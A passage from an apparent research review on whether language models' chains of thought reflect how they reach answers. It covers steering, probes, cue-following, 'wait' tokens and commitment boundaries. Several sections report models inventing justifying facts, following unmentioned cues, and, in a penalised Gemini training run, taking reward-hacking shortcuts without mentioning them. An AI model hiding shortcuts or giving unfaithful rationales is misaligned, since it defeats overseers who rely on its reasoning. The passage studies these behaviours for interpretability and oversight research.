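(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure in its table at this strength is 11%.) Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the changes were not just the result of disturbing the model. But the effect varied widely, and on When2Call steering suppressed only 9% to 11% of GLM-Z1-9B's tool calls at every strength tested.

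When steering led to a tool call, the reasoning usually justified the call. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it again noted that the tool only changes the volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models acted as judges, comparing the steered and unsteered responses and sorting the differences into six categories. Across both steered models and both sets of requests, the judges agreed on the category of 161 decisions that had flipped towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered response either invented facts to support the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. The test partly guarantees this result, because a model that calls a tool without the information it needs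 has to make something up.

When steering instead prevented a tool call, the judges found invented support in only 4 of 88 cases. More often the model's reasoning ran longer or went back and forth between the options. In one case, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the steered model raised the possibility that the search tool also needed the name of the state. It wrote nearly three times as much as usual and then asked the user for more details. The doubt had some basis, because the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as its example of a city.

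### Answers that don't need the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that a model determines before its chain of thought, which they call pre-committed answers. They used five small instruction-following models with no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

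The researchers first took 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52% of its answers about sports.

They then trained probes to predict the answer from the activations just before the reasoning. For anachronisms and social questions, the probes scored above 0.98 in every model. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Logic was also the task on which reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. So the answer was easiest to predict where the models needed reasoning least, as one would expect if they work out harder answers while writing.

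A low probe score does not prove that an answer depended on the written reasoning. Qwen 2.5 3B had one of the lowest scores on the logic questions, at 0.69, yet none of its 50 answers changed when the researchers removed the reasoning. The model could presumably work out those answers when it had to give them, even though the probe could not find them beforehand.

Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally strong steering in random directions. In the smaller models, random steering also changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if it reduced the model to guessing.

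When steering led to a wrong answer, another language model checked whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the answer followed from it. In some cases the steered model invented a premise that supported the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that he could plausibly have shot a free throw. In other cases the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

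Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises are too well chosen to come from a model whose ability to reason has broken down. This is convincing for examples like Messi, but such examples were a minority. In a random sample of 200 responses that the judge had classified, 47 had false premises that supported the answer and 40 had true premises that did not. Another 108 had false premises *and* an answer that didn't follow from them. (The judge passed the remaining five as sound, though all the answers were wrong.)

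### Through the text or around it

An early leaning can affect the answer directly, or it can affect what the model writes, which then affects the answer. Suppose Jess wakes up on Tuesday already inclined to go to the hospital, and this inclination makes her think about how lonely her father must be. If that thought gets her out of the house, it is a cause of her trip, even though the inclination came first.

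In the limes example, the steering must have affected the answer directly, because everything the model wrote supported the opposite answer. The Messi example has two possible explanations. The steering may have fixed the answer and also produced a false premise to support it, in which case the premise was a post-hoc rationalisation. Or the steering may have produced the false premise, which then led the model to the wrong answer.

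Another experiment by Cox and colleagues shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. Without steering the models, they edited correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer but did not state it. This changed 52% to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions, depending on the model, even though probes were almost perfect on these questions and removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of answers. A model can therefore have an answer ready and not need its reasoning to give it, but still change that answer if the reasoning points the other way. On the social questions, the edited reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers, so those answers seem to have been more firmly settled.

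The experiments on tool calls also suggest that the text matters. Steering had less effect on Qwen3-4B when its thinking was switched off. On When2Call, steering towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with thinking and 29% without it. Steering away from a call changed 49% with thinking and 18% without. If the reasoning only reported a decision the model had already made, switching it off should have made little difference. A natural explanation is that steering shifts the reasoning slightly at each step, and the steps build on one another.

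Another explanation is that both teams kept steering while the model was writing, so a longer text gave the steering more opportunities to act. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the answer itself, and acknowledge that this may have directly influenced the choice of answer. Both experiments therefore tested the effect of continuous steering towards one outcome, not what the model's state before the reasoning would have done by itself.

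One could separate the two routes by swapping texts between steered and unsteered runs. Let $e$ be the model's normal early state and $e'$ the steered one, and let $t$ and $t'$ be the texts that the model writes in each case. With the text fixed at $t$, the direct effect of the early state on the probability of a tool call is

$$P(\text{call} \mid do(e'), do(t)) - P(\text{call} \mid do(e), do(t))$$

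and the effect of the changed text, with the early state left as it was, is

$$P(\text{call} \mid do(e), do(t')) - P(\text{call} \mid do(e), do(t))$$

If the first difference is large and the second is near zero, the text follows the decision, and the post-hoc reading is right for that case. If only the second is large, the early state has its effect through the text. When Okcu and colleagues mixed prompts and reasoning in their maze, the model's choice mostly followed the reasoning, even though the activations computed from the prompt were present from the start.

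Cox and colleagues also tried their methods on gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning model that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied. Their probes did considerably worse than on the other models, except on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, because training rewards them for text that leads to correct answers. But gpt-oss-20b sends each token through only some of its internal parts, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. They could still predict its tool calls well before the reasoning began. So Cox and colleagues' steering may have failed for technical reasons, and how early a decision can be read may depend on the kind of decision as well as on the model.

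### How much the reasoning changes

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared eight models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, including tests of common sense, law-school admission questions and graduate-level science. They asked each model for an answer before it reasoned, then checked whether its final answer was different. The answer changed in 25% of cases for models trained to follow instructions, 24% for models trained through reinforcement learning to reason, and 65% for distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model.

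The 65% probably overstates how often distilled models reverse a decision. Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 19% of the common-sense questions right, about the same as guessing among five options. An instruction-following model of the same size from the Qwen family got 87%. More likely, the distilled model could not answer sensibly in a format that left out its usual reasoning, rather than knowing so much less about everyday life, so its first answer was not much of a decision.

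Averages for each type of model also hide large differences between tasks. Reasoning barely changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the common-sense questions (85% before, 84% after), but raised it from 32% to 89% on the logic puzzles from the law-school test. The model therefore needed its written reasoning for the puzzles but could mostly have done without it for the common-sense questions.

A model can also reason its way back to its first answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean the reasoning had no influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. This probability stayed nearly flat in the instruction-following models on most tasks, though it moved more on the difficult science questions. In the distilled models it usually rose, often sharply towards the end. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B often had flat probabilities, while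 QwQ-32B's shifted noticeably even when its answer stayed the same.

### Causes the text does not mention

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still mislead by leaving out another cause. Suppose the question about the train adds that a professor thinks it will arrive before three. The model makes a mistake in its working, gets an arrival time of 14:55 and answers "yes". The working led to the answer, but the professor's opinion, which the text never mentions, may have led to the mistake. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, including by omission.

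Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test for omissions in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). They put misleading cues in prompts and found that models could follow a cue while giving a plausible explanation that didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. According to Cox and colleagues, these models revealed that they had used a hint in less than 20% of samples.

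Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two cues. One was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option, and the other was a block of technical information about the question with an answer marked in it. They selected the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue as a reason for that answer. Mentioning the cue in passing did not count. The table shows the range of acknowledgement rates across models and two sets of questions, corrected for switches expected by chance.

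| Type of model | Professor's opinion | Answer marked in the technical information |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (3 models) | 1–11% | 0–1% |
| Trained to reason (2 models) | 40–42% | 33–72% |
| Distilled (3 models) | 33–51% | 0–41% |

The models trained to reason acknowledged the cues far more often than the instruction-following ones, but they still usually failed to acknowledge the professor.

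In two of the distilled models, the probability of the answer suggested by the cue often rose during reasoning in which the model never acknowledged the cue. If the cue had already determined the answer, that probability should have been high from the start, so the reasoning seems to have helped lead the model to the answer even though it omitted the real influence. In the models trained to reason, the suggested answer was usually likely from the beginning, even when the model openly acknowledged the cue. In those cases, the reasoning reported the cue's influence correctly but did little to bring about the answer.

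The cue was still in the prompt each time the researchers measured these probabilities, so the text may not have caused all of the rise. The transplants by Macar and colleagues isolate the text's effect better, because the new prompt did not contain the professor's hint.

### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any of its released models, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or "reward hack", gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result as an example of why Google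 does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The number of shortcuts that the model mentioned must have fallen by much less than 61%. Suppose shortcuts became 26% more common, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned about 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80. The number mentioned would have fallen by about 10%, while the number not mentioned would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Most of the 61% fall would have come from the model writing less about each shortcut or describing it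 in different words.

In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it includes only one small run of each kind.

By the end of the penalised run, the model often took shortcuts without mentioning them, so it didn't need to mention them to take them. The rest of its reasoning may still have mattered, because a model could work out, line by line, a program that passes the tests without doing the task, and never call it a shortcut.

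## Steps that make a model change its approach

Reasoning models often write "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" and then recheck a line, start again or try another method. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampling sentences that went back over earlier work shifted the final answers more than resampling most other kinds of sentence. But these sentences contain more than their opening word, and the model might have changed its approach without that word, just as a model can take shortcuts without mentioning them.

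### The word, the state and the change

Suppose a model is solving a problem by algebra, writes "Wait" and turns to geometry. There are several possible explanations:

- The word triggers the change. The model writes "Wait" out of habit or by chance, and a new method becomes likely because new methods followed that word in its training text.
- An earlier internal state, such as a sign that the algebra is failing, produces both the word and the change. "Wait" is then like the barometer reading that falls before a storm.
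- The state acts through the word. It makes "Wait" likely, and "Wait" makes a new method likely.

Different interventions separate these explanations.

| Intervention | The word triggers the change | The state produces both | The state acts through the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the word, leave the state | Changes stop | Changes continue | Changes stop |
| Insert the word without the state | Changes appear | Nothing happens | Changes appear |
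| Alter the state | Nothing happens | Changes appear | Changes appear if the model can write the word |

These are extremes, and a real model may combine them. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as the state from which each new computation starts, so it leans towards the view that the text carries the process forward. But attention also gives later tokens access to activations from earlier positions, so a sign of trouble can influence the new method without going through the word "Wait".

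Any internal state before the model writes "Wait" depends on the prompt and the steps so far. If the model wrote in an earlier step that the algebra gave a negative length, that step may be the reason it changes its approach, and "Wait" may be no more than a link between that step and the change.

### Before the model writes "wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a state in a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used another language model to find where the DeepSeek model backtracked in 300 traces. They then computed a steering direction from the DeepSeek model's activations shortly before those places, much as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for tool calls. Steering the model along this direction made it produce "wait" and "hmm" more often. The direction worked best when computed from activations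 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

The researchers also computed a direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the model the distilled one was made from, as it read the same traces. In the distilled model, this direction was about as effective at causing backtracking as the first, although it did not directly raise the score of "wait". Neither direction made Llama-3.1-8B backtrack. In Dretske's terms, training was a structuring cause, because it made an existing kind of state trigger a new kind of behaviour.

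This is good evidence that something already makes backtracking more likely before the word appears. But Ward and colleagues measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm", not changes of method, and adding random noise also raised the count somewhat. The direction was sometimes present when the model didn't backtrack and absent when it did, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

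In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same distilled model. They trained a program to break the model's activations into 32,768 components, called features, and estimated how much each contributed to the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it. They kept the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. They steered these features one at a time while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100.

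Strengthening the features that raised the probability of "wait" often made the model write only "WaitWait...". Strengthening some of the features that lowered this probability had more varied effects, making the model start again, express doubt or wrap up. In one continuation, the model wrote "Let me get back to the main point" and returned to its initial approach, which shows that a model can change course without writing "wait".

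These examples all come from one problem. Troitskii and colleagues also tested the model on 100 mathematics problems, steering four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of each answer. Without steering, the model solved 81 problems. When they steered any of the three features that lower the probability of "wait", it solved between 79 and 84, and its answers were typically 21% to 39% longer. Steering the fourth feature, which raises the probability of "wait", made answers 45% longer and cut the number solved to 61.

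In both studies, the researchers kept steering the model's internal state while it wrote new text. The steering could have changed the reasoning directly, or indirectly by making certain words more likely. Steering the state while blocking those words would help separate the two effects.

### Forbidding the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words without any steering, including "wait", "alternatively", "but", "maybe" and "check". They set the words' scores so low that the model would almost never choose them. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics competitions before and after the ban.

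| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Each AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran each test five times, so two percentage points amount to three attempts out of 150. The ban made no clear difference to accuracy on these problems, so the models didn't need these words to reason through them. They did need to reason, though. When the researchers got them to skip their reasoning, accuracy fell, in QwQ-32B's case from 73.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2024.

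The models also kept checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B found a root that did not satisfy the original problem and discarded it without using any of the forbidden words. We would expect this if an internal state can lead to a correction by more than one route. The ban did more harm on problems with pictures. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on one set fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, and its answers became 60% shorter.

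The shorter answers suggest that the words do affect what follows, often by starting checks that don't change the answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a trace in which two early "Waits" were productive, while a late one led the model to question a step it had already confirmed and write about 700 more tokens. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly finds that "wait" typically introduces a new consideration before the probability of the answer jumps, and a check or restatement afterward. The effect of "wait" therefore seems to depend on what the model has already worked out.

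A milder intervention makes words such as "alternatively" less likely for a while, to keep the model from dropping a line of thought too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) after finding that two reasoning models changed their line of thought about five times as often in wrong answers as in right ones. They also report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer.

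That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers used two other models to identify promising lines of thought, and in a test these models accepted 18% of the wrong ones. If an answer contains seven wrong lines of thought, and the models err independently on each, they will accept at least one about 75% of the time.

The comparison of right and wrong answers also has a flaw, because a hard problem may cause both frequent switching and a wrong answer. The penalty is a better test because it changes the switching directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on several problem sets. On AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% across 20 combinations of penalty strength and duration, with no obvious trend, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

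### Adding the word

Inserting "Wait" into a model's reasoning tests whether the word changes what the model writes next. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted it whenever their model tried to end its reasoning, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. They also prevented the model from stopping, so part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning and not from the word. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports inconsistent results from the same method. Some answers went back and forth between alternatives, and most hardly changed.

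Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, provides stronger evidence that the word "Wait" can trigger a correction. He placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models he tested, which had no special training in reasoning, often corrected the user's error but not their own. As a result, their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was their own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without "Wait" and 86.8% with it.

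Tsui inserted "Wait" himself, so the word appeared whether or not the model was about to write it. But the error was in the text, so the model's activations may have contained signs of it, and "Wait" may have made the model act on information it already had. Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the model's own errors from the user's. Steering along this direction made two models correct more of their own errors, but adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction. The word and the steering therefore seem to work through different mechanisms.

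In these experiments "Wait" always followed a real error, so they don't show what such a prompt does to correct work. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a small model twice on the same problems, the second time adding "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. If the added words had no effect, these two numbers should have been about equal.

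In mathematics, the second run corrected about 23% of the first run's wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. The added words still helped overall because the first run had produced about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On cryptic crossword clues, the second run corrected about 7% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 62% of the right ones.

### "Okay" and "To"

The first word of a trace can affect everything after it, even before the model has written that anything is wrong. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, made distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 begin their reasoning with different words. The models usually checked their work and backtracked after "Okay" or "Alright", but tended to give a short, direct solution after "To". The opening word changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

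Starting a response with "Okay" generally helped in mathematics. One question asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. When a model chose its own opening, it carried a digit wrongly and answered 116. When the researchers made it start with "Okay", it worked out the sum in two ways and got 146, which is correct. But the same opening did harm on simple factual questions. Asked for the capital of Greece, a smaller model answered Athens when it began with "The". When it began with "Okay", it mentioned Athens, then rejected that answer and gave Thessaloniki.

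"Okay" gives no reason to doubt that Athens is the capital, so its effect here looks like habit. The distilled models learned from a mix of direct solutions and ones with a lot of backtracking. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such examples rarely explain why a solution takes one approach rather than another, so models learn to choose an approach from superficial cues.

In one experiment, a model had to find the value of a target variable by following one of two chains of equations. Models trained on solutions that simply started down the correct chain became very confident in their choice, even when it was wrong. In another version, each training solution first listed the variables on which the target depended and gave this as the reason for choosing a chain. After training on these solutions, the smaller model was right 93% of the time on its first attempt and almost always within two.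 Writing the list meant tracing the correct chain back from the target, so it helped the model find the right chain as well as justify choosing it.

### When switching pays

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, use a simple model of problem-solving to work out when a change of approach helps. A solver starts with approach $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and an attempt with that approach succeeds with probability $\theta_i$. After a failure, the solver switches to another approach, chosen at random, with probability $\rho$. If it has two attempts, the possibility of switching raises its chance of success by

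$$\rho\sum_i \pi_i(1-\theta_i)(\bar{\theta}_{-i}-\theta_i)$$

where $\bar{\theta}_{-i}$ is the average success rate of the other approaches. The factor $\pi_i(1-\theta_i)$ is the probability that the solver starts with approach $i$ and fails. Switching therefore helps when failures come mostly from approaches that are worse than the alternatives.

Take two approaches that the solver tries first equally often, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.1. After a failure, the probability that it was using the weak one is

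$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.82$$

If it always switches after a failure, the probability of failing and then succeeding is

$$0.5\times0.9\times0.8+0.5\times0.2\times0.1=0.37$$

If it stays with the same approach, the probability is

$$0.5\times0.9\times0.1+0.5\times0.2\times0.8=0.125$$

The first attempt succeeds 45% of the time, and two attempts succeed 82% of the time with switching and 57.5% without it. A solver that always abandons its first result and answers with the other approach, even when the first result was right, succeeds only 45% of the time, no better than a single attempt. In this example, switching helps only when it is done in response to failure.

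Even a real failure isn't always a good reason to switch. If the solver starts with the better approach 90% of the time, a failure is more likely to come from bad luck than from a bad method. In that case, the probability of failing and then succeeding is 0.09 with switching and 0.153 without. *SmartSwitch* (2025) makes a related point about language models, that switching is harmful only when it is too frequent and hasty.

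The calculation assumes that the solver knows when an attempt has failed. A language model usually has to infer this from its own work, for instance when two results disagree. Choraria and colleagues did not test this part of their theory on real models, because a model that writes "Wait" may be starting a new approach or continuing the same one.

### Responding to failure

When models change course without prompting, their answers are often worse. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found such shifts in 6.31% of more than a million traces. In the smallest model they studied, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without, but much of this gap comes from sliding-block puzzles, on which the model shifted often and almost never succeeded. In mathematics, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower in traces with a shift, even after they adjusted for differences between problems.

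They conclude that the shifts reflect instability rather than insight. But if a model changed course because its work was going badly, we would also expect more shifts in traces that end in failure. Their data on uncertainty count somewhat against this explanation in mathematics, where shifts were less common in traces with more uncertain token choices, but on crosswords they were more common. Average uncertainty is only a rough guide, since a model can have low uncertainty throughout a calculation and then change course because the result is impossible.

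The best evidence that models respond to a particular failure comes from experiments in which researchers insert an error into the text. When Kang and colleagues changed a digit in an addition, gpt-oss-20b usually pointed out the error and corrected it. A general habit of reconsidering would not explain why the correction matched the error. But correcting a digit is a smaller change than abandoning a method.

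None of these experiments separates the effect of a reported failure from the effect of "Wait" on the choice of method. To do that, researchers could insert a step that reports a specific problem with the current method, or a similar step that reports no problem. They could then follow each with "Wait" or a neutral word. If the report made the model switch to a method that avoided the problem, even without "Wait", the step would be acting as a reason. If "Wait" made the model switch just as often after a step that reported no problem, the change would be a habit.

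## Steps that settle the answer, and what makes a model stop

Once a model has written "so the train arrives at 15:05", it would probably answer "no" if someone interrupted it. But it may go on to write "Wait, let me check that" and add up the times again before it produces the end-of-thinking token. It may even do the sum once more in the answer itself. Three events can therefore happen at different times:

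- the answer settles, so that further reasoning no longer changes it;
- the model writes the end-of-thinking token;
- the model actually ceases to reason.

### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examines when answers settle in three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions. The researchers forced each model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. They also measured its confidence in the answer it gave after its full reasoning, using the probability of that answer's first token.

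If $p_i$ is this confidence after sentence $i$, and $p_0$ is the confidence with no reasoning at all, the gain from each sentence is

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose the model's confidence in "no" starts at 0.30, then rises to 0.35, 0.40, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 after successive sentences. The third sentence raises it by 0.55 and no other raises it by more than 0.05, so the third sentence is the boundary.

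Real traces often look like this. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in the gemma model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports something similar for five models, which produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching the answer they eventually gave.

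Before the boundary, the answer a model would give often changes. In about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on one of the mathematics sets, the model would at some point have confidently given an answer other than its final one. After the boundary, confidence in the final answer never fell below the halfway point between its starting and final levels. The models began sentences with "wait" or "but" about as often as before, so these words are a poor guide to whether the answer is settled. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal because they seem to have little or no influence on the answer.

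They tested this by randomly selecting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems and raising or lowering each by up to 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This is good evidence that the earlier steps matter more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers corrupted the earlier steps, they also removed the later ones, so the model had no intact working to use, whereas it still had the earlier steps when they corrupted the later ones. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier steps and keep the later ones, which often repeat the same calculations. If the answer then stayed the same more often, the earlier and later steps would be partly like the two bullets from the firing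 squad, each able to produce the result without the other.

The 72% also means that heavily corrupting the later steps changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model does read those steps, and different ones could have led it to a different answer. This doesn't show that the original steps contributed to the original answer, since the model gave the same answer when the researchers cut them off.

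### Looking back from the final answer

Suppose the model misreads the journey time as 45 minutes and by its third sentence is confident that the answer is "yes". In its ninth sentence it checks the time against the question, corrects the mistake and switches to "no". Because Scalena and colleagues measure confidence in the final answer, they would put the boundary at the ninth sentence, and the check would count as reasoning before the boundary. If the check had found no mistake, the boundary would have been the third sentence, and the same check would have counted as epiphenomenal.

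So it is partly true by definition that nothing after the boundary changes the answer. The early boundary and the sharp rise are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

The researchers left out traces in which the model was already right without reasoning. The whole chain of thought may have been unnecessary in many of these, so the results probably understate how much text models write after they could have answered. But the researchers also required the full reasoning to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which excludes most cases in which a model reasons its way from a right answer to a wrong one.

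The final answer isn't available while a model is still writing, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the boundary from the activations. They used it for early exit, ending the reasoning before the model does. On the mathematics problems most like those used in training, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the reasoning and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, early exit saved only 6% of the reasoning, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

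Another way to avoid hindsight is to track what happens to the first answer a model writes down. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this with eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the passages that followed a candidate answer kept that answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

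That is a small gain, but many of the first answers were already right and could not be improved. If 70% of first answers are right, a gain of three percentage points means that the later reasoning fixed, on balance, one in ten of the wrong ones.

In some models, later reasoning does more harm than good. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) compared the final answers of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with those it would have given at the best moment to stop. Reasoning past that moment changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong answer on 5.1%. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, across six models, full reasoning scored 9.03 percentage points below the best stopping point.

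Choosing the best point afterwards inflates that figure. Guan and colleagues estimated accuracy at each point from 16 sampled answers. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 20 points, the best of them would score about 73% by chance. Even so, they found that most later steps made no measurable difference. Among those that did, harmful changes became relatively more common as the reasoning went on, and steps that spoil a right answer are not epiphenomenal, because they change what the model answers.

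### Inspections that find nothing

A check in a model's reasoning may leave the answer unchanged because the answer is right. Similarly, a safety inspector may find nothing wrong with a lift and let it run. The lift would have run that day without the inspection, but it would be odd to call the inspection idle, because the inspector would have closed the lift if the cable had been frayed. Frankfurt's driver, who coasts downhill without touching the controls, is likewise guiding the car because he would intervene if necessary.

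To test whether models catch errors in their own reasoning, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models and let them continue. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7% of cases on school-level word problems and 81.9% on harder mathematics. The other three models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, openly corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes in the word problems. So at least in Qwen3-4B, text that would normally just confirm the working can change when the working contains a mistake.

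A model may notice a planted error more easily than its own, because the misunderstanding that caused its own error may also affect its check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their completed work. When a check signalled an error, there was one about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions also passed.

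The timing of a check also seems to matter. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), checks of a recent step are about three times as common as checks of the whole solution, and they often correct the step. Checks of the whole solution mostly restate the answer, right or wrong. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checks made after an answer did especially poorly. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

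Some checks after the commitment boundary seem to pass the answer whether or not it contains an error, while others would have caught an error if there had been one. Cutting off the reasoning can't distinguish the two kinds, because the answer stays the same in both cases. Researchers would have to insert an error before the check and see whether the check responds to it. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later steps are useless, since these steps might have effects that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as helping the model with a follow-up question.

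### When the end-of-thinking token becomes likely

A model can keep reasoning after its answer is settled. The probability that it would say "no" if forced to answer can be high while the probability that it writes the end-of-thinking token next is tiny.

*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the token's rank among possible next tokens. In the paper's account of a typical trace, the token first falls below 10,000th place as the model restates the problem. It rises to about 1,000th as the model finds an approach, moves between 100th and 1,000th while the model works and checks, and then climbs to first. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy levelled off about 60% of the way through, when the token still ranked around 1,000th.

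Their method inserts the token before it reaches first place. At token $t$ of the reasoning, it does so if the token's rank is no greater than

$$\tau = \lfloor t\,e^{-0.8H} \rfloor$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write. After 500 tokens, the token has to be among the top 335 if the entropy is 0.5, but among the top 45 if the entropy is 3. The method is therefore more cautious when the model is undecided, and less so as the reasoning gets longer.

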